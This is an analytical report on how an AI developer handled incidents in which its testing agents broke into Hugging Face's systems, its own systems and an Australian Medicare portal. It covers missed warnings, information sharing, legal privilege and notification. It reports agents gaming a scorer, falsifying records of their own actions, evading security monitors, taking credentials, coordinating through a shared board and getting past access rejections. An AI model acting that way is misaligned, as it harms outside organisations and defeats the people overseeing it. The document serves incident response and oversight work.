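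The alert that finally started the investigation, on 19 July, was about unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were attacking separately from Hugging Face. Responders at first saw no connection between the two attacks. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned about its part in the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face.

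The account of who knew what in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. METR (2026) reviewed the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research but concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may later provide some of the missing explanations.

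### When executives reject a warning

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures as a result. The full article is available at DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

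The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the claim does not rest on memory alone. However, the employees are anonymous, and the article does not reproduce the emails in full. The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that OpenAI takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The article quotes no denial of the exchange. Two weeks before the article appeared, Fried and Sabin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally.

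A new reporting channel would not have helped the two employees, because the executives read their emailed warning and put the schedule first. There is no published evidence that the observation by the team that saw the board in May reached anyone with the authority to act. The June alert reached the on-call staff, who decided it did not justify stopping the run, but the leaders who handled the July outage never learned the significance of what the staff had found.

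Lost warnings and rejected warnings need different remedies. A developer can keep warnings from getting lost by naming a recipient for each kind, requiring that person to acknowledge each one, and keeping old alerts where the next responder will find them. If an executive rejects a warning, the developer can require a written reason and let the employee who raised it take it to someone who is not responsible for the launch date, such as a member of a board committee. A written reason also protects an executive who considered the evidence carefully and found it weak.

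For an alert like the one in June, a developer can leave less to the judgement of the person on duty. Under the severity triggers OpenAI is drafting, the on-call staff would probably have had to pass on the news about the message board even if they were right that the run could continue.

Executives may also have found the emails harder to act on than an alert. The employees described a weakness in the monitoring and could not point to a particular run that OpenAI should stop that night. Fixing the weakness would have taken time immediately, while the benefit was uncertain and might have come months later. But better monitoring would have improved detection of any later problems, so general warnings deserve a formal answer even when nothing has yet gone wrong.

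How a company responds to one warning also affects whether people send the next. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. In a shared chat channel, Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron's researchers could dismiss the remark because they do not work for OpenAI, but an employee who expected the same reaction from a senior manager might keep quiet.

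### Judging with hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about events such as an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known.

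A team may know something that the rest of its company does not, and reporting on OpenAI shows how easily this difference is lost. OpenAI admitted only that an internal team had seen its models reaching the internet, and that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "knew" in late May. Its title also overstates the admission, since an earlier response might still have failed to prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is closer to the evidence in describing warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

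OpenAI's repeated phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" is also biased, because it suggests that nobody could reasonably have understood the signals when they appeared. A fairer test is to list what a person knew that day and ask what a careful colleague would have done with it. On 27 June, if OpenAI's account is accurate, the on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages through a shared service and using it to move around the network. They had no reason to predict an attack on Hugging Face, and hacking tests probably produce many alerts that turn out not to matter. Letting the run continue may have been defensible, although even a small probability of harm would have justified stopping it. Failing to tell the alignment staff and the response leaders is much harder to defend, because telling them would have taken only a message or two.

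By 5 July, the case for caution was already strong. The agents had taken over a service that was supposed to help contain them. Even without knowing about the board, responders had reason to doubt that the environment was secure and to ask for more than a repair of the known weakness before resuming the tests.

Assessing the executives is more difficult. Suppose they receive 40 serious-sounding warnings a year, and two of them come before an actual incident. A newspaper reader hears about those two, and executives who set them aside look reckless. To judge the executives fairly, the reader would also need to know about the other 38. If most of those were also about poor monitoring, the executives look worse. If they were about 38 unrelated dangers, and acting on any one would have delayed a release, the executives had a harder choice. OpenAI could publish such a count without naming the employees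 who sent the warnings.

Hindsight can also make new safeguards look better than they are, including the monitoring that OpenAI believes would have raised the alarm before the breach. In its shorter account, OpenAI explains that for its retrospective review it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the behaviour in this incident. If the monitor it now uses has the same improvements, testing it on the July events doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. The early results are not reassuring. DT Next reports that in September one of OpenAI's models got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected.

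### Facts that only one person knows

Even if OpenAI had brought everyone who knew part of the story into one meeting in early July, they might not have worked out the whole of it. Psychologists have studied this problem since *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). In that experiment, groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. One candidate was the best on the full evidence, and most groups chose that candidate when every student had read all of it.

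In other groups, the researchers spread the best candidate's strengths among the four students, so that each knew only some of them. Together, the students still had all the facts and could have found the best candidate by talking, but most of these groups chose a worse one. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining what each of them knows.

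*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled the results of many such experiments. In these experiments, groups talked far more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were much less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting through a computer instead of face to face made no difference. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions, so getting those facts mentioned is worth some effort.

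Part of the explanation is chance. If each person in a meeting has a probability *p* of mentioning any given fact he or she knows, the probability that a fact known to *n* people comes up is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of the four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30 per cent of the time. Social habits widen the gap. People form a view from their own facts before the meeting and then argue for it, and a fact that a colleague can confirm sounds more reliable than one nobody else has heard.

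A hypothetical meeting at OpenAI on 6 July brings together someone from the team that saw the internet access in May, a responder from 27 June, and two engineers who were repairing the service. All four would have known about the outage and the flaw behind it, so they would naturally have talked mostly about those. The other facts each had an innocent explanation: one agent had probably reached the internet by accident, and the scanning in June had come from a hacking test. Together, though, these facts suggested that agents in different runs were cooperating and could get out, which would have made a restart on 7 July look very risky.

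There is no published evidence that such a meeting took place. If the people concerned never met, the experiments do not explain what went wrong, because their participants with relevant information were already in the same room, while OpenAI's leaders would first have had to find out that the people with such information existed.

Incident teams differ from the students in other ways. The students had a fixed set of facts, could not look anything up, and faced a choice that the researchers had designed to have a best answer. Responders can search a log or phone a colleague, and they usually know who specialises in what, which should make it easier to ask the right person. But they also have to deal with rank, deadlines and fatigue, and new facts keep arriving while they talk.

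Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing Groups*, came closer to real working conditions. They formed teams from a resident physician, an intern and a medical student, and showed each member a different version of an interview with the same patient. The teams were still more likely to mention shared facts than unshared ones, and mentioned them earlier. However, the residents, who led the teams, repeated more and more of the unshared facts as the discussion went on.

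This suggests that trained teams with a leader have the same bias, and that the leader can partly correct it. The cases were invented, so the results do not show how strong the bias would be in a real incident at an AI developer. Before anyone offers a theory, an incident commander can easily guard against the bias by asking each person what they know that is not yet in the shared incident record. The most junior person should probably answer first, because it is harder to mention an awkward fact after a senior colleague has explained it away.

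### Counting the handoffs

Suppose a researcher notices something strange and tells the on-call responder, who tells the security lead, who tells the incident commander. That makes three handoffs. If each passes the warning on 80 per cent of the time, the commander hears about it with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51 per cent. Every person in this chain is fairly reliable, and the warning still gets lost almost half the time.

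The researcher might also have a second route of the same length through different people, perhaps by way of the alignment lead. Each route fails with probability 1 − 0.512 = 0.488. If the routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.488 × 0.488, or about 24 per cent, so the warning gets through about 76 per cent of the time. The same calculation for shorter and longer chains gives the following results.

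| Handoffs on each route | One route | Two independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% |
| 2 | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 51% | 76% |
| 4 | 41% | 65% |
| 5 | 33% | 55% |

Removing handoffs also helps. Two routes with five handoffs each are only slightly better than a single route with three, and a direct call from the researcher to the commander is better than either.

The figure of 80 per cent is only for illustration, and nobody has published a measured rate for an AI developer. The calculation also depends heavily on the two routes being independent, which they seldom are. Suppose both begin with the same on-call responder. Then her handoff has to succeed before the second route can help, and the probability becomes

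0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.64)²] ≈ 0.70.

If both routes also end with the same overworked manager, it falls to about 61 per cent.

Two routes can also fail together even if they have no people in common. People on both may believe that a hacking test is bound to look alarming, or may be hurrying to meet the same release date. If pressure before a launch lowers the chance that each handoff succeeds from 80 to 60 per cent, a warning gets through a single three-step route only 22 per cent of the time, and through at least one of two such routes only 39 per cent of the time. The second route is then least reliable during the weeks when the company is testing its newest model.

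In an AI incident, the agents may also interfere with the warning. On 19 July, less than three hours after OpenAI's security tool raised its alert, agents had read some of that tool's own credentials. If they had used these to silence the tool, every warning route that began with it would have failed. In the technical report, OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat them all at once. Warnings should likewise have several independent routes. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans. Employees who report something odd are therefore a useful second source of warnings, at least until agents learn to hide from them too.

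Informal contacts sometimes provide a second route. DT Next recounts that in September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a serious ChatGPT flaw through OpenAI's official programme, where the report stalled. It reached the right engineers after one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. A new employee or an outsider without friends at OpenAI would have had only the official route.

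Asking for acknowledgement may be a better use of effort than building a second route. Suppose each sender expects a reply and tries once more if none comes. If the two attempts are independent, each handoff now succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and three in a row succeed about 88 per cent of the time (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96). That is more reliable than two separate routes without acknowledgement, and it requires only a few extra messages. A developer worried about overloading its staff could require replies only for warnings about containment, unauthorised coordination or possible harm to outsiders.

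Acknowledgement helps only with warnings that people have overlooked. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June and advised against stopping the run, so sending it to them again would probably have produced the same answer. It would have been more useful to also send it to someone likely to see it differently, such as an alignment researcher with no stake in finishing the test.

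## What limits information sharing inside the company

Company rules may prevent that alignment researcher from reading the alert. Developers share much of their information on a need-to-know basis, only with people whose work requires it, and they usually restrict more during an incident. Some of the reasons are sound, but every restriction can create siloed knowledge, which is information that one team has and another team needs but lacks. Whoever sets the restriction often cannot tell in advance whose work a fact will affect.

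### Good reasons and their costs

Responders have to protect evidence from colleagues, because an engineer who logs into an affected machine to look around changes its records. In an AI incident, they also have to protect it from the agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed from the Hugging Face incident. All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests. The researchers also thought it possible but unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July.

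If only two forensic engineers may open the logs, an alignment researcher who would recognise the agents' behaviour has to wait for the engineers. The technical function can avoid most of this delay by restricting access to the original logs and giving every investigator a copy, since reading a copy does not affect the original.

Personal data remains a problem even when people work from copies. An agent that breaks into another company may bring back that company's secrets, so the evidence can include material the developer has no right to hold. OpenAI reports that its agents took rows from private datasets on Hugging Face. The fewer people who read such material the better, but someone has to open a file and see what it contains before anyone can accurately warn the affected party. The commander can have one engineer open it and report only the kind of data and how many people it concerns.

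Details of an unpatched vulnerability, a software flaw that the maker has not yet repaired, could help attackers break into other companies that use the same software. After reporting the flaws its agents had exploited, OpenAI helped JFrog, the software's maker, test the repairs. Agents may also read such details. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of a machine through a flaw that had recently become public, and an internal page describing an unrepaired flaw would be just as useful to them. But the teams that run vulnerable machines cannot protect them against a flaw they don't know about. Telling those teams to switch off a particular service by six o'clock protects the machines without explaining how to attack them.

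Companies also restrict information to prevent leaks, because an early theory may be wrong and an affected party should not learn of its own breach from a newspaper. But telling fewer people also lowers the chance of finding someone who holds a missing fact. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who hears about the incident has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking the details and a 3 per cent chance of knowing an important fact the responders lack. If these chances are independent across employees, the formula for whether a fact comes up in a meeting, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, applies to both. With 10 people, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent and the chance of learning an important fact is about 26 per cent. With 60 people, the chances are about 11 and 84 per cent. If agents may still be inside another company's systems, finding a missing fact probably matters more than avoiding the embarrassment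 of a leak.

The commander can often get the fact with little of the risk by asking many people a narrow question and sharing the answers with only a small group. "Has anyone seen agents leaving files for each other?" reveals far less than the shared incident record. If OpenAI had asked its research staff that question on 5 July, it might have reached the team that had seen the message board in May.

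Developers guard the details of internal-only models even more closely, since rivals could copy the methods behind them. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A responder who finds agents exchanging notes should know about this training, because it makes it more likely that the agents are working together and will keep trying. She does not need to know the methods OpenAI used. A developer could therefore keep a one-page description of each internal-only model for responders, covering what it was trained to do, which safeguards are off and which teams are running it.

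OpenAI also locked up the model afterwards, telling Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could no longer use it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that investigators could not rerun it to test their explanations of what it had done.

### How legal privilege works

Lawyers also have a reason to limit circulation, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants whom a lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product immunity exempts material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company that has suffered a breach can try to bring its investigation under both protections.

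1. The company calls an outside law firm, in many cases through a telephone number on its insurance policy.
2. The law firm, the company and a cybersecurity firm sign a three-way contract under which the investigators work at the lawyers' direction.
3. The investigators send their findings to the lawyers, who pass them to a small group of decision-makers.
4. If somebody sues and demands the findings, the company argues that the investigators were helping its lawyers to give advice or prepare for the lawsuit.
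5. A judge decides whether that was the real purpose, considering such things as who hired the investigators, what they did and who received their work.

A claim of legal privilege can fail in court, as it did for Capital One, an American bank. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) describe the case in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. In 2019 the bank lost the personal data of 100 million customers. It hired a law firm the day after discovering the breach, and together they hired the security company Mandiant. Mandiant's report went first to the lawyers, who shared it with the bank's legal department, board and some technical employees. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, finding that the report served mainly a business purpose. The court noted that technical and management staff had received copies, and that the bank had a contract with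 Mandiant before the breach.

The bank had shared the report with people who could use it to repair the bank's defences, and the court counted this against the bank. The ruling gives lawyers good reason to advise clients to write less down and share it with fewer people.

### Effects on investigations

Many lawyers do give that advice. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and at least two researchers attended, one of whom took notes. The researchers later sent the interviewees a summary of the findings and asked whether anything in it contradicted their experience.

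None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did want a report, they often edited the wording. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several objected particularly to written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, the list could become evidence of negligence after the next breach.

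The lawyers also controlled who could talk to whom. Practices varied, but at the strictest firms every email and call had to include outside counsel. Most lawyers kept strategic discussions to a small "control group" of decision-makers. Employees who knew the company's systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered the group's questions. One investigator said that short-lived evidence might no longer exist by the time a request had passed through the lawyers. Others complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when they relayed it.

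Many of the lawyers thought that spoken recommendations, or a lawyer's memo summarising them, gave clients enough guidance. They also argued that investigators' early theories are often wrong and can look damning later. One described a chief executive who decided at once that intruders had entered through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach had begun earlier. Some lawyers disagreed. One said that if he were a judge, the lack of any report or recommendations would look like an attempt to hide information.

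The researchers acknowledge that interviews like these show how the practices work but not how common they are. They did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who might have defended the practices differently. They argue that lawyers overestimate the legal danger, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. That argument is weaker for an AI developer whose own agents did the damage, because the victim knows whom to sue. Its lawyers would have more reason to worry and might restrict information even more tightly.

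But hiding facts from responders gives the company little legal protection. Privilege covers what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts, and opponents in a lawsuit can usually obtain the logs. A developer can therefore keep times, actions and confirmed findings in an incident record that every responder may read, while its lawyers assess liability in a separate document. The record should label theories as unconfirmed, which would address the lawyers' reasonable objection about early mistakes.

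Another option is to run two investigations. After a breach at the retailer Target in 2013, a court protected the investigation done for the company's lawyers, while a separate one for the payment-card industry remained open to discovery. None of the lawyers in the study ran two investigations mainly to protect privilege, and they generally considered doing so too expensive. A large AI developer could afford it but might struggle to find enough people who understood the model to staff both. Schwarcz and colleagues instead propose changing the law to protect response documents whether or not lawyers are involved, and to require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence.

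OpenAI describes CrowdStrike and its other outside experts as "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement is ordinary. CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020. OpenAI has not reported that the arrangement limited what responders wrote or shared, and it published a 37-page technical report on the incident.

### A channel the agents cannot read

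Restricting a document to ten people does little to protect it if an agent has one of their passwords. In July, OpenAI's agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and got into it. On 19 July they also obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's own secrets and for another that controls access to its cloud systems. Whether or not the agents read anything useful, responders to such an incident have to assume that an agent could be reading their messages.

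An intruder who learns the response plan can prepare for it. In 2022 Microsoft reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ had joined its victims' crisis calls to learn how the victims were responding. An AI agent might look for the same information because it helps with its task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Agents trying to hide evidence of cheating could have been equally interested in a discussion of how OpenAI had detected them.

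Responders therefore need a separate channel, with its own accounts and devices, that does not depend on the company's usual login system. The company has to set it up and test it before an incident, because an invitation sent through a compromised messaging platform could also reach the intruder. People should also confirm one another's identities by voice or in person. The main drawback is that the record is split, so somebody has to copy decisions from the separate channel into the shared incident record. That record may also need to move to a separate system until security staff are confident that no agent can read it.

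AI assistants that summarise meetings or search company files could also read the incident channel, so responders should remove them from it. But working without any AI may be impractical. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found no specific case of the model lying to them, but could not rule out that it had. A developer can reduce this risk by giving copies of the evidence to an unrelated model on a separate system and having people check its most important findings.

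### What the outside reviewers could see

A company that invites outsiders to investigate also decides how much they need to know. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for their review, and it reached an agreement with them on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

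The reviewers received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. This was generous access to sensitive material. On the first two visits, though, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI gave them a much fuller set after they pointed out this limitation.

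The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The formal review period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

That window excludes the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The alert of 27 June fell within the formal dates, but none of the seven questions covered how staff had handled it. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in, and how the behaviour arose in training. The review therefore provides almost no evidence about why OpenAI failed to stop the agents sooner, though it is good evidence about what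 they did in one week.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the published version to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The reviewers state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders influenced some judgement calls in the drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings.

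The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, which would let them study causes that this review could not. For an incident in which staff missed warnings, reviewers would also need the alerts and the messages in which employees discussed them. Because these could show that particular managers made mistakes, a company may be more reluctant to share them than the agents' transcripts.

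### Going outside the chain of command

Access rules can also hide a manager's mistake from everybody who might correct it. An employee who notices this needs to know whom she can tell without losing her job.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. It protects staff whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act uses that term only for risks on the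 scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

This leaves large gaps. In the invented incident, the on-call responder and the alignment researcher would probably count as protected staff, but a communications employee under pressure to say that no patient data was read probably would not. The break-in at a dental software firm also falls far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, would help more because it protects any employee who tells a government agency or a superior about something she reasonably believes is illegal.

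Neither Californian provision lists journalists among the people an employee may tell. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, does protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report.

The Californian Act also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From these updates, employees could at least learn whether the company had rejected their warning or lost it. Every confidentiality notice a developer issues during an incident should state that it does not restrict reports to the authorities. Otherwise, an employee whom lawyers have told not to discuss the incident with anyone may reasonably think that they cannot report it to the attorney general.

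### Who gets which facts

A developer can settle most questions about access before an incident. The table below shows how the company in the invented incident might do so.

| Role | Facts needed | Facts withheld | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | Earlier alerts about the same system; which safeguards are off; what she may stop | Training methods; contents of stolen files | Duty manager |
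| Incident commander | All confirmed facts, open questions and disagreements | Names in stolen files; working attack code | Privacy lawyer for names; head of security for code |
| Security engineer | Logs; the credentials the agent used; details of the flaws | Training methods; contents of stolen files | Incident commander for methods; privacy lawyer for files |
| Alignment researcher | The agent's reasoning; what its training rewarded; a copy of the logs | Working credentials; contents of stolen files | Incident commander for credentials; privacy lawyer for files |
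| Communications staff | Confirmed facts; what is still unknown; what the affected party should do | Details of unpatched flaws; the model's design | Incident commander |
| Company lawyers | When each person learned what; dated decisions; the kinds of data taken | Working credentials; attack code | Incident commander |
| Outside reviewers | Transcripts; earlier alerts; interviews with the staff involved | Personal data; trade secrets unrelated to the incident | A board committee |

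Exceptions have to be quick. At 15:40 on the day of the invented incident, a security engineer notices that the agent opened a file on the dental software firm's server. The evidence includes a copy of the file, but she isn't allowed to read it, so she calls the privacy lawyer, who gives her access for one hour. At 16:00 she tells the commander that the file lists patients' names and gives him a rough count, without copying any names into the shared incident record. If the lawyer had not answered within ten minutes, the company's rules would have let the commander approve the request himself and record his reason.

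## Notifying affected parties and governments

Unlike an employee, an affected party often can't ask for information about an incident, because it doesn't know that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, and OpenAI didn't email the agency that runs it until 83 days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that without the email the break-in "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

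### Choosing the recipient, the caller and the channel

The developer should first notify the people who run the affected system, since they can close the entry point, change passwords and search their own logs. If the system belongs to a government, its national cybersecurity agency may need to look for the same intruder elsewhere, and a minister will have to answer for the breach in public. Individuals whose data the agent read may also need a warning, although the system's operator can usually reach them more easily than the developer. The developer must also notify regulators when the law requires it.

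In a serious case, an engineer and a senior executive should both contact the organization being notified on the same day. The engineer can explain what the agent did and which logs to check, but will probably reach only other engineers. The executive can promise evidence and staff time and can reach someone of similar rank, but can't answer the engineers' questions.

Many organisations publish an email address where outside researchers can report security flaws. This works for researchers who can wait a few days for an answer, but it is a poor choice for a developer whose agent has already used a flaw, because staff may check the address only once a day and have to sort through trivial or fraudulent messages. They may also mistake an unexpected email saying that a famous company's AI has broken into their server for a fraud. A phone call to the duty security staff is quicker, and they can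 verify the caller by ringing back on the developer's published number. Until they have done so, the caller should withhold the details of any unrepaired flaw.

How soon to call, and how certain to be first, are harder questions. OpenAI got both wrong in Australia, by its own admission.

### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. On 23 November 2026, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled a timeline from them.

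At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then turned to a Medicare portal that researchers use for aggregate statistics. The portal rejected some of its requests, but the agent found a way around the rejections and retrieved both public and non-public data.

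After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September. It sent the email to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that one of its models had used it to read some internal files and settings. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

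Services Australia staff found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived, during what the agency calls a "daily sweep" of the inbox. On Monday the cybersecurity team began checking whether the flaw was real, and started repairs at about the same time. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September.

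It was nine days after OpenAI's email before news of the breach reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The messages record further delays by OpenAI and show that officials worried the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

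| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, once staff had opened the email, Services Australia |

OpenAI therefore accounts for at least 29 of the 38 days between its discovery of the incident and the Prime Minister's office hearing about it. Its share may be larger, because the documents show that it had recorded the incident by 12 August but not when somebody first noticed it.

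The Australian delay was shorter but easier to avoid. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, and its analysts were checking the flaw on Monday night. A phone call to the centre on Thursday could have started that work four days earlier. Agencies that invite the public to report dangerous flaws should have staff reading those reports at weekends.

OpenAI's wording probably slowed the response further. OpenAI described a vulnerability, so the staff asked whether the vulnerability was real. If OpenAI had opened by saying that one of its agents had entered the portal on 19 June, the staff would have had more reason to ask what the agent took and who else in government needed to know. Four days after OpenAI reported the intrusion, McDonald was still telling his colleagues about a "potential" flaw, though the published timeline does not prove that the wording caused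 the delay.

A developer also can't assume that the recipient will pass on a warning quickly. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that Australia's national auditor found Services Australia had processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. Those breaches involved personal information, which the Medicare agent apparently never saw, so the figure measures a different process. Still, it suggests that OpenAI should have contacted the national cybersecurity office as well as Services Australia.

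The harm seems to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that Medicare's main system was safe. The portal was an old, separate system, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. But the flaw stayed open for at least a month after OpenAI knew of it, and any other intruder could have used it during that time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also ordered an investigation into why the government's systems had failed to detect the break-in.

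### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI at first attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had delivered the news, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

On 6 October, Kwon flew to Sydney to give evidence to a parliamentary committee on AI. He apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected parties. A committee member asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that staff saw the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their "technical counterparties".

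OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts, and it emailed an inbox for security flaws because it saw the incident as a technical problem. That view was partly right, because the engineers who run a server are the people who can repair it. But when a foreign company's AI breaks into a government website, the government also has a diplomatic problem and possibly a crime to investigate. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had broken the law. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with the German wiki, when it treated its agents' behaviour mainly as a research question.

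Waiting for more facts is harder to defend. OpenAI knew enough by 12 August to write the incident down. It may have spent the next month ruling out access to patient records, and Australia would certainly have wanted to know whether those had been accessed. But Services Australia could have helped check, since it had the portal's logs and knew which files were sensitive.

The number of cases would have made any such policy worse. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, which goes back to November 2025, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Suppose five investigators each need three days to establish the facts of a case. They would take 60 days to finish 100 cases, and the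 average organisation would wait about a month to hear. If they first spent an hour on each case sending a short warning, all 100 organisations would hear within three working days.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had changed its practice and would now notify affected parties immediately, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. It would then work through the facts with them and send regular updates. It would also make sure that several parts of a government knew about the incident.

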